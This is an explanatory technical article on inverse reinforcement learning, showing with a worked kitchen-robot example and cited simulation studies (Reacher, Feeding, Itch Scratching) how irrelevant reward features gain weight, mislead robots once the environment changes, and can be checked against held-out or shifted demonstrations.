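# Too many features in a learned reward: how irrelevant features harm generalisation, and how validation against demonstrations can limit the harm

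## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what counts as too many features

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. A reward function scores each situation, and a robot can plan by searching for the course of action with the highest total score. Engineers usually write these functions by hand. In IRL, a person demonstrates the task instead, and an algorithm searches for a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been a good choice. Most versions of IRL build the reward from features, which are numbers such as the distance to a stove, and the algorithm sets a weight for each one.

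A list of features can leave out something the person cared about, in which case no setting of the weights can express it. It can also include things the person did not care about, and some of these may pick up weight, so that the reward encodes preferences the person does not hold. Superfluous features are harder to notice than missing ones, because a reward that includes them can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and lead to bad behaviour only when the surroundings change, for example when furniture is moved.

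### States, trajectories and features

Suppose a robot carries dishes from a kitchen table to the sink. Its state, s, consists of the positions of the robot, the sink, the stove and a child's ball on the floor at one moment. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states on one trip. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The owner has steered the robot through the job a few times. She kept it away from the stove but did not care about the ball.

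The usual reward in IRL is a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and θ is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. If a feature equals 1 when the robot stands next to the stove and 0 otherwise, a weight of −2 lowers the reward by two points whenever the robot is there. The linear form is not very restrictive, because a feature can be any function of the state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a separate feature for every pair of state and action would allow fully general rewards.

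Rewards add up over a trajectory, so the total depends only on the trajectory's feature counts, φ(τ), which are the sums of each feature's values along the way. The total is R(τ) = θ·φ(τ). A trajectory with three moments beside the stove has a stove count of 3, regardless of when they occur. Two trajectories with the same counts earn the same reward whatever the weights θ, so the choice of features determines which differences between trajectories can affect the reward.

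### Fitting the weights

People do not act perfectly, and an algorithm that took every detour as a deliberate choice would learn nonsense. The standard remedy comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference between paths beyond what the counts require. It has the form

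p(τ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ))

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. The paper gives an approximation for environments where outcomes depend partly on chance.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, turns out to be simple:

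gradient = demonstrator's average feature counts − learner's expected feature counts

Suppose the kitchen allows only two routes of equal length, one with a stove count of 0 and one with a stove count of 2, and the owner takes the clear route nine times out of ten. Her average stove count is 0.2. At a weight of zero, the model makes both routes equally likely and so expects a count of 1. The gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the algorithm lowers the weight. The weight settles at about −1.1, where the model also gives the stove route one chance in ten. When every action has a certain outcome, any point where the counts match is a best fit, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

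The update depends on mismatched counts and on nothing else. Whether the person cared about a feature does not enter the calculation.

A person can also teach by comparison. In preference-based reward learning she sees two trajectories and picks the better one, and the algorithm fits a reward to her choices. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

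P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))]

This is the maximum-entropy model with the choice narrowed to two paths. With a linear reward, the probability depends only on θ·(φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)), the weighted difference between the two sets of counts. A pair of trips with the same ball count therefore carries no information about the ball's weight. If the trips people prefer also happen to avoid the ball, the comparisons can be misread in the same way as demonstrations.

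### Why learn a reward at all

A simpler method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, without learning a reward. But small mistakes take the robot into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to copy. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) cites the known result that these errors accumulate quadratically with the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error.

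A reward's larger advantage is that it should carry over to new scenes. If the owner moves the sink to the opposite wall, copied actions take the robot to where the sink used to be, but a reward for reaching the sink and avoiding the stove still describes the job. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where copying the expert's exact path would be useless because the traffic is different each time. They call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

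An algorithm recovers a reward that fits the demonstrations, which may not be the true reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, because for any observed policy, a large set of rewards makes that policy optimal. These include the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. The maximum-entropy model excludes the zero reward in a different way, since zero weights would predict that the owner takes the stove route half the time, and she does not.

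Other ambiguities remain. Suppose the reward also adds a point for each step towards the window and subtracts a point for each step away from it. These points add up to the same total on any trip from the table to the sink, so the ranking of trips and the owner's behaviour do not change. This kind of addition is called potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave each kind of data unchanged. If two rewards lead to the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, and the same holds for preferences over trajectories. The data also do not determine the reward for moves that are impossible in the training environment.

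None of this need matter. As Skalse and colleagues observe, ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. For a robot that stays in the kitchen where it learned, Abbeel and Ng proved something close to that. Write μ for a policy's average feature counts (they discount later moments, which does not affect the argument) and θ* for the true weights, scaled so that their length is at most 1. Then

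|θ*·μ(learner) − θ*·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖

If the two sets of counts lie within ε of each other, the learner's true reward is within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm's estimate of the weights is quite wrong.

The guarantee does not extend to new environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for every true reward there is another, indistinguishable from it in the training environment, that can take any value wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. Demonstrations from several environments reduce this ambiguity. In theory, two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a counterexample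 for realistic fits, in which a reward makes both experts look nearly optimal but performs very poorly in a third environment.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm this does in practice. They generated small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, collected 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, and tested each method in 1,000 new environments. They measured worst-case regret, the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, in a version that includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. The table gives this regret in hundredths of a reward unit for two kinds of training set: an evenly varied set, in which any two environments differ strongly, and an unevenly varied set, in which some environments resemble each other and others are unlike the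 rest.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, demonstrations from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied actions, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen for what they would reveal | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse than plain copying in both columns. With varied demonstrations, the learned reward did better than copying, though only barely when a simple rotation was used with the unevenly varied set. These are toy worlds with an idealised expert, and every state and action had its own feature, which makes the feature list about as long as it can be. Villin and colleagues did not test a short list of well-chosen features, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the loss such a list would prevent. The figures do show that learning a reward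 does not by itself ensure transfer to new environments.

In a maze task from the same work, the algorithm that selected its own training environments often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert had nothing to gain in these mazes, so it wandered at random through the open cells, which showed that none of those cells mattered to the reward. A demonstrator who heads straight for the goal provides little evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

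### Too few features and too many

A feature is salient if the demonstrator's true reward depends on it, and non-salient, or irrelevant, otherwise. In the kitchen, nearness to the stove and arrival at the sink are salient, while nearness to the ball is irrelevant. A feature set is under-specified if it lacks at least one salient feature.

Here, an over-parameterised reward is one that includes non-salient features. The usage follows *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), whose method, ALGAE, adds features one at a time to avoid "over-parameterizing" the reward with non-salient ones. An irrelevant feature does damage only if its weight is not exactly zero. The most likely cause of a non-zero weight is a spurious correlation, a link between the irrelevant feature and good behaviour that holds in the training data but need not hold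 elsewhere. If the ball lay beside the stove on every trip, the owner's path avoided both, and the demonstrations don't show which one she meant to avoid.

A feature set can have both faults. A list that includes the ball but omits the stove is under-specified and also yields an over-parameterised reward. This combination is particularly bad because the algorithm can then account for the owner's detours only through the ball's weight.

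Extra features also increase the number of demonstrations needed, although estimates of how much differ. Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm on a large grid divided into 64 regions, each with its own feature, and roughly one in ten regions carried any reward. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which regions those were, without giving the values. In their theory, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows slightly faster than the number of features. Ziebart and colleagues derive a much weaker, logarithmic dependence for the error in the estimated feature counts. However, more demonstrations reduce only the errors due to chance. Baimukashev and colleagues prefer small feature sets because they limit the effect of noise and of "pseudo-correlation", and pseudo-correlation does not shrink with sample size. If the ball always lies by the stove, a thousand trips through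 the kitchen provide no more information about the ball than ten do.

Deep-learning researchers use "over-parameterised" differently, to describe a neural network with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Some of these networks fit their training data exactly, including its random errors, and still predict well on new examples, which researchers call benign overfitting. That finding doesn't show that irrelevant features are harmless, because it concerns random errors and new examples from the same source as the old ones, whereas a spurious correlation is a regular pattern that causes trouble when the source changes. The sense of "over-parameterised" that concerns irrelevant features also doesn't depend on the ratio of parameters to data. A reward with three weights, learned from a thousand demonstrations, is over-parameterised in this sense if one of the weights is on an irrelevant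 feature such as the ball.

A learned reward also differs from an ordinary prediction because a robot acts on it. The robot plans to reach the states that score highest, which may be states the demonstrator never entered. Researchers call a difference between the training situations and later ones a distribution shift. Rearranging the kitchen can cause such a shift, and so can the robot's own behaviour when it follows the learned reward.

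### Checking a reward against demonstrations

The natural safeguard is to fit the weights to only some of the demonstrations, then compare the learned behaviour with the held-out ones. Ziebart and colleagues did this in an early large-scale study. They divided GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers into about 13,000 trips, discarded the unusable ones, trained on a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Their model used 22 feature counts per route, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left turns. Its most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a baseline that always predicted the fastest route.

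A test like this exposes a reward that has fitted chance patterns in particular trips. But the held-out trips came from the same drivers in the same city, so a correlation found throughout Pittsburgh's traffic would improve the score just as much as a real preference. Detecting a reward that relies on such a correlation requires shifted test data, meaning situations that differ from the training ones in a way that breaks the correlation. In the kitchen, that means new trips with the ball on the other side of the room, or with the sink moved so that the best route passes the ball.

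The comparison can take two forms. One is action agreement, the share of states in which the learned policy picks the demonstrator's action. It requires no features, which is an advantage when the features are in doubt. But it treats all disagreements alike. Going left around the table where the owner went right counts as an error even if she would not have minded, and a step against the hot stove counts no more than a harmless disagreement in the middle of the floor.

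The distance between feature counts, ‖φ(learner) − φ(demonstrator)‖, ignores differences in behaviour that leave the counts unchanged, and Abbeel and Ng's inequality uses it to bound the difference in true reward. The bound holds only if the feature list includes every salient feature. If the list omits the stove, a trip that passes very close to the burners can be at distance zero from one that stays well away. Irrelevant features cause the opposite error, because a robot that passes the ball at a different distance will seem to have strayed from the demonstration even if the owner wouldn't object. Measuring the distance with the same features used in the reward is therefore not an independent check of the feature list.

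## A small worked example: how an irrelevant feature gains weight

This example uses a smaller kitchen and invented numbers so that readers can check each calculation by hand. We write each route's feature counts as (stove, ball), the number of steps beside the stove and the number beside the ball. The owner's true weights are (−2.2, 0), so each step beside the stove subtracts 2.2 points and steps beside the ball don't affect the score.

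### Correlation

During training the ball lies next to the stove, and the robot can take one of two routes. Route A avoids both objects and has counts (0, 0). Route B passes both and has counts (1, 1). The maximum-entropy model gives

P(A) = exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(θ₁ + θ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(θ₁ + θ₂)]

where θ₁ is the stove's weight and θ₂ the ball's. Only the sum of the weights affects the probability. The owner takes A on nine trips out of ten, and the best fit to those trips is a sum of −2.2 (more exactly, minus the natural logarithm of 9). The trips contain no information about how to divide that sum between the stove and the ball.

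How the sum is divided matters once someone kicks the ball across the room. Route C now has one step beside the stove, (1, 0), and route D has two steps beside the ball, (0, 2). The owner would usually take D. A reward that divides the sum equally scores C at −1.1 and D at −2.2, so a robot that plans with it takes C, past the stove.

| Learned weights (stove, ball) | Probability of A in training | Probability of C, past the stove, in the new scene |
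|---|---|---|
| (−2.2, 0) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| (−1.1, −1.1) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| (0, −2.2) | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The robot prefers C once the ball has more than a third of the total weight. A learner whose feature list omitted the stove would also get the last row.

Trips with the ball moved can distinguish these rewards, but held-out trips from the training kitchen cannot, because all three rewards give every such trip the same probability. With the ball moved, the stove-only reward gives D a probability of 0.9 and the equal split gives it 0.25, so if the owner takes D once, that trip favours the stove-only reward by 3.6 to 1. One trip is not conclusive, since she takes the other route one time in ten. If she takes D five times in a row, the odds reach about 600 to 1.

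The same trips would also correct the fit if the algorithm could train on them. The first scene requires θ₁ + θ₂ = −2.2, and the second, where she takes D nine times in ten, requires 2θ₂ − θ₁ = 2.2. Adding the two equations gives 3θ₂ = 0, so the ball's weight, θ₂, is zero and the stove's, θ₁, is −2.2.

### What the usual penalties do with the tie

Most fitting programs settle how the sum is divided between the weights. They usually subtract a penalty for large weights, because without one the best-fitting sum would have been minus infinity if the owner had happened to take A on every trip. One common penalty, called L2 or ridge, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Another, called L1 or the lasso, is proportional to the sum of their absolute values.

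For a fixed sum s = θ₁ + θ₂, some algebra gives

θ₁² + θ₂² = s²/2 + (θ₁ − θ₂)²/2

which is smallest when the two weights are equal. The squared penalty therefore settles on (−c, −c), with c just under 1.1 if the penalty is weak and smaller if it is strong. Omitting the penalty does not avoid this result. An algorithm that starts both weights at zero and follows the gradient gives them identical updates, and it also ends at an equal split.

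The absolute-value penalty is the same for all three rows of the table, because |θ₁| + |θ₂| equals the size of the sum however the algorithm divides it, as long as neither weight is positive. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved both results for any pair of identical features. They considered predicting a number with squared error, but their argument relies only on the fit depending on the sum of the weights, so it also applies to the choice between routes.

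In practice, the order in which the software updates the weights breaks the tie. According to lecture notes by Breheny, a program that updates one weight at a time will return different lasso estimates depending on the order of the features. In the kitchen example, if the weights start at zero, the feature listed first gets all the weight, so the order in which an engineer lists the features could determine whether the robot keeps away from the stove.

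The units of a feature also affect its weight. Suppose the engineer records the ball in half-steps, so that route B has counts (1, 2) and the trips fix θ₁ + 2θ₂ at −2.2. A unit of weight on the ball now changes the reward twice as much as a unit on the stove, for the same penalty. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019) show in their course slides that the absolute-value penalty puts all the weight on the feature with the larger scale, while the squared penalty divides it in proportion to scale. Here the two penalties give weights of (0, −1.1) and about (−0.44, −0.88), and both rewards send the robot past the stove. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) make a similar criticism of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. They argue that it needs precise knowledge of the features, including their correct scales.

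Zou and Hastie regarded the equal split as an advantage. They were choosing among thousands of genes. Genes that work together tend to be correlated, and a biologist wants to see the whole group. Their elastic net adds a squared penalty to the absolute-value penalty partly to get this effect. The equal split has some merit in a reward too, because it keeps half of the aversion to the stove, whereas an unlucky tie-break keeps none. But it also guarantees that the ball gets weight.

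### Chance

The ball was perfectly correlated with the stove. A feature unrelated to the owner's preferences can also gain weight, because over a limited number of trips it will correlate slightly with her choices by chance. Suppose she makes 50 trips through differently arranged kitchens, and the feature list includes the number of blue floor tiles along each route.

We can measure fit by the log-likelihood per demonstration, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what she did. A short calculation gives the size of the luck effect for one irrelevant feature, whose true weight is zero. It assumes that the N demonstrations are independent, that N is large compared with the number of features, and that the model is well specified, meaning that she chooses with the model's probabilities for some setting of the weights.

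1. Near its peak, the training log-likelihood is roughly a parabola in this weight. Call its curvature I. Its slope at zero is an average of N independent terms, one per demonstration. Each has mean zero, because zero is the true weight, and in a well-specified model each has variance I. The slope g therefore has variance I/N.
2. A parabola with slope g at zero and curvature I peaks at g/I. This is the fitted weight, θ̂. Its average is zero and its variance is (I/N)/I² = 1/(NI).
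3. The peak is higher than the value at zero by ½Iθ̂². On average this is ½I × 1/(NI) = 1/(2N), which is the gain in training fit.
4. For new demonstrations, the expected log-likelihood peaks at the true weight, zero, with the same curvature. The fitted weight misses that peak by θ̂ and loses ½Iθ̂², which again averages 1/(2N).

The curvature cancels, so the change in log-likelihood does not depend on the feature's units or on how much it varies. The contributions of k irrelevant features add up, so training log-likelihood rises by about k/(2N) per demonstration and held-out log-likelihood falls by about as much. For N = 50 and k = 10, each change is about 0.1 per demonstration. Over the 50 training trips the gain is about 5, so ten irrelevant features make the owner's recorded choices look roughly e⁵ ≈ 150 times as probable.

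The two halves add up to a gap of k/N between training and held-out fit. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) derives this gap as the basis of Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula that corrects a model's training score for its number of parameters. *Finite sample improvement of Akaike's Information Criterion* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds on the held-out half that are close to k/(2N) when the sample is large enough.

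One condition of the derivation is that different weights give different predictions, and the ball beside the stove violates it. Adding this ball to the feature list neither raises the training fit above what the stove alone achieves nor lowers the held-out fit, so it creates no gap between the two. Irrelevant features that fit chance patterns in the training demonstrations do create a gap, which held-out demonstrations from the same kitchen are enough to expose.

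The held-out trips need to be numerous. The difference in log-likelihood between the reward with the ten features and the reward without them has a standard deviation across trips of about √(k/N), or 0.45. Ten held-out trips therefore estimate the average difference with an error of about 0.14, which is larger than the 0.1 effect to be detected. About 80 trips would reduce the error to half the size of the effect. Cross-validation, which holds out each demonstration in turn, makes better use of a small collection.

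Real demonstrations also don't fully fit the assumptions. If the owner repeats each of ten trips five times with little variation, her 50 trips carry little more information than ten, so the harm from chance is greater. People also don't choose exactly as a maximum-entropy model assumes, and when the model is misspecified, the gain and the loss need not be k/(2N).

Penalties help much more here than they did with the ball. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) studied logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the choice between two routes. He proved that with the absolute-value penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With the squared penalty, it grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features on some problems where a single feature determines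 the answer. This is because the squared penalty treats a mixture of features exactly like a single feature. An algorithm that uses it would make the same predictions if someone replaced the original features with a rotated set of mixtures, so it cannot exploit the fact that only one of the original features matters.

Ng also ran the comparison with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of them relevant, and used 30% of the data to choose the strength of the penalty. As the number of features grew, the error stayed low with the absolute-value penalty but rose quickly with the squared penalty towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

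### Optimisation

Correlation and chance put weight on an irrelevant feature. Optimisation can make that weight harmful even when it is too small to notice in the training data. Suppose the robot's top speed on a trip is also a feature. The owner does not care about speed, but the fit gives it a weight of 0.02, while delivering the dishes is worth one point. In training the robot never went faster than 5, so speed added at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, too little to outweigh a delivery.

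The robot then gets a stronger motor and can reach a speed of 100, where the same weight adds 2.0 to its score. If it cannot stop at the sink at that speed, it must choose between delivering slowly, which scores at most 1.1, and racing around the kitchen, which scores 2.0. A planner that maximises the score will race. Something similar happened to Reacher, a simulated robot arm that learned to spin instead of reaching for its target.

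Maximum-entropy fitting would have corrected the weight if trips at a speed of 100 had been possible in the training kitchen. The model would have predicted far higher speeds than the owner's, and fitting would have lowered the weight to reduce the mismatch in feature counts. But the old motor could not make such trips, so the training data did not correct the weight. A reward learned from comparisons would have the same problem if all the trips people compared were slow.

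Held-out slow trips would not have revealed the problem either. If two otherwise equally good routes differ in speed by 2, the curvature I is ¼ × 2² = 1, and a false weight of 0.02 lowers the held-out log-likelihood by ½ × 0.02² = 0.0002 per trip. By the standard used above, it would take about 40,000 held-out trips to distinguish that loss from zero. With 50 training trips of this kind, chance alone typically produces a false weight of about 0.14, so an estimate within 0.02 of zero would be unusually accurate. It would be much easier to let the robot plan with its new motor and compare its speed with the owner's.

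For uncorrelated features and squared error, Zou and Hastie show that the absolute-value penalty subtracts the same amount from the size of every weight, stopping at zero, while the squared penalty divides every weight by the same number. Suppose the weights start at 2.2 on the stove and 0.02 on speed. If the absolute-value penalty subtracts 0.05, they become 2.15 and 0, and the robot no longer has a reason to race. If the squared penalty halves them, they become 1.1 and 0.01, and the robot's plans do not change because they depend only on the ratio between the weights. However, the absolute-value penalty can't be relied on to remove a false weight that a correlation supports, because lowering that weight makes the fit worse unless the true feature's weight changes to compensate.

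### How many demonstrations the classical guarantees require

If an irrelevant feature only added noise, one remedy would be to collect more demonstrations, and theory offers an estimate of how many. To match the demonstrator's average feature counts, the learner must first estimate them from m demonstrations, and the second theorem of Abbeel and Ng gives a number that suffices. With k features, each between 0 and 1, the learned policy's true reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

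m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, for example 20 when γ = 0.95.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. The chance of an error above τ is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). Adding up these chances for k features gives at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m), which is where the logarithm of k comes from. The factor of k at the front arises because Abbeel and Ng need the straight-line distance between the two lists of counts to be small, and k errors of size τ can add up to a distance of τ√k. Each feature's estimate must therefore be √k times as accurate, which takes k times as many demonstrations.

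Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed that factor by bounding the largest single error instead of the distance. In the best case, with no other approximation errors, their requirement is

m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The 18 replaces 2k, so this bound is higher than the original below nine features and lower above nine. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe that the sharper analysis applies to both their algorithm and the older one, and they do not claim that theirs needs fewer demonstrations. The nearly proportional growth in the original theorem therefore probably comes from the way it was proved, and the logarithm is the better guide to how irrelevant features affect these methods. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) obtains the same logarithm for estimating the averages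 of k features, with a similarly short proof.

The formulas give the following numbers for ε = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| 9 | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 66 million | 6.0 million |

Going from 4 features to 100 multiplies the first requirement by about 40 and the second by 1.6. The first row corresponds to a calculation in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024), which gives 1,624,056 and 3,654,126 demonstrations for a regret threshold of 0.1 in small grid worlds. The paper does not give the discount factor, but 0.95 with four features reproduces both figures.

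These numbers are far above what the tasks need. Trinh and colleagues also worked with a grid of 25 cells, where an expert could show the right action in every cell with 25 single-step demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula requires about a billion trajectories at ε = 0.1, yet their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few. The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for features that vary as much as numbers between 0 and 1 can, and partly because the theorem has to hold for the worst-case true reward and environment.

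Trinh and colleagues' comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. They measure regret as a fraction of the difference between the best policy and a random one, while ε in the theorems is in raw units of reward. With γ = 0.95 the total reward can be as high as 20, so an ε of 0.1 may be much stricter than a regret of 10%. If the best policy beat the random one by 5 points, a regret of 10% would equal an ε of 0.5. Abbeel and Ng's bound would then fall to about 65,000 demonstrations, which is still impractical for a person steering a robot by hand.

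*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the bounds depend on the number of features and not on the number of states, so a large kitchen needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same feature list. By contrast, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that chooses which states to ask about, and its bound grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, though the paper does not claim that the bound is tight.

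According to the theorems, each extra feature slightly raises the number of demonstrations required. Omitting a salient feature does more harm, because it leaves an error in the reward that further demonstrations do not remove, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to that error. An engineer who considered only these two effects would list every feature that came to mind.

With Syed and Schapire's method, an irrelevant feature can also prevent a robot from improving on the demonstrator. Their algorithm looks for a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward the features allow, and sometimes it finds one that does better under all of them. Each added feature enlarges the set of possible rewards, so the guaranteed improvement may shrink and cannot grow. If the owner sometimes brushes past the stove through carelessness, a robot could improve on her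 by taking a detour past the ball. But once the features include the ball as something she might dislike, the algorithm can no longer count that detour as an improvement.

The theorems cover only the training environment, and the larger harm occurs outside it. In training, equal weights on stove and ball lead to route A, as the true reward does, so they fully satisfy Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. In the scene with routes C and D, the same weights send the robot past the stove.

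## Simulated robots trained with irrelevant inputs

Researchers mostly use simulation to measure what an irrelevant feature does outside the training data. They write down a true reward, hide it from the learner, and later use it to score the robot's behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this kind. Their learned rewards ranked more than 90% of unseen pairs of trajectories correctly, but in two of the three main tasks, the robots trained on those rewards failed at least 90% of the time.

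### The precedent in imitation learning

The phrase "causal confusion" comes from work on behavioural cloning, the direct copying of actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light, so it does well on recorded drives, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. A network trained without the dashboard in its input has to respond to a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

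De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of some standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite another group's driving results from a realistic video game. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

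The same thing happens on physical robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf. It should pull horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top, but in the demonstrations each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. Against a white background, the policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded only 44% of the time, often because it pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%.

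### Three tasks with a known true reward

Tien and colleagues tested whether learned rewards fail in a similar way. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Reacher has the simplest true reward:

R = −(distance from fingertip to target) − (size of the motor commands)²

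Five of the thirteen inputs determine this reward. Three give the fingertip's position relative to the target, and two give the motor commands. The other eight are the joint angles, the joints' angular velocities and the target's coordinates. These are irrelevant features, which Tien and colleagues call distractors, but an engineer could easily include them because they are a natural way to describe a robot arm. The Feeding task has 21 distractors and 19 relevant inputs, and Itch Scratching has 23 distractors and 19 relevant inputs.

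The training data were preferences between trajectories. To produce trajectories of varying quality, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random for between 0% and 100% of its steps. They labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred, so no people took part. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 training comparisons, and another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 test comparisons.

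The reward was a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, which they fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to train one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
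|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has low test error but produces bad behaviour once a robot optimises it. To check that reinforcement learning was not at fault, they scored the failing policy and a good one with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher in all three tasks, with 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, so the training had succeeded in maximising the wrong reward.

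HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, also did badly when trained on the reward learned from the largest dataset. The same check showed that the fault lay in the reinforcement learning, because the learned reward ranked the good policy higher. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

More comparisons helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.057 with the smallest dataset to 0.437 and then 0.603 with larger ones. In Reacher it rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, and in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013.

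These findings apply only partly to demonstrations. A feature that goes along with good behaviour can gain weight from comparisons or demonstrations. But Tien and colleagues fixed their comparisons before training the robot, whereas maximum-entropy IRL repeatedly checks the learner's expected behaviour against the demonstrator's. These checks would expose some false weights that a fixed set of comparisons misses. The accuracy figures also don't apply to demonstrations, because ranking pairs of trajectories is a different test from matching a demonstrator's behaviour.

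### How the arm learned to spin

Tien and colleagues then removed the distractors from Reacher's input a few at a time. Performance rose almost linearly as they did so, and removing all the distractors improved it drastically.

With the distractors present, the robot folded its arm and spun. To find out why, Tien and colleagues calculated how much the learned reward changed with a small change in each input, which is the neural-network equivalent of reading off a feature's weight. Angular velocity had a slight positive effect because the network had learned a correlation in the training data, where states with high velocity tended to have slightly higher true reward. The effect was small at the speeds in the training data, but a spinning arm moves much faster, and at those speeds the velocity terms added up to more reward than the robot could get by reaching the target.

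The learned reward had faults besides its treatment of velocity. It increased with the vertical distance between fingertip and target, which it should have penalised, and it rewarded effort at one of the two joints.

IRL might have handled the spinning better. Unlike the kitchen robot with its old motor, the simulated arm could reach high speeds during training, so matching feature counts could have corrected the weight.

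Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error there involved a salient feature. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network received the spoon's position relative to the mouth, with a sign that shows whether the spoon is in front or behind. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so moving the spoon backwards was almost always an improvement. As a result, the learned reward kept increasing as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. Pruning the feature list would not correct this, since the robot needs that input to find the mouth. Comparisons that included trajectories behind the head could have shown where the reward should start to fall.

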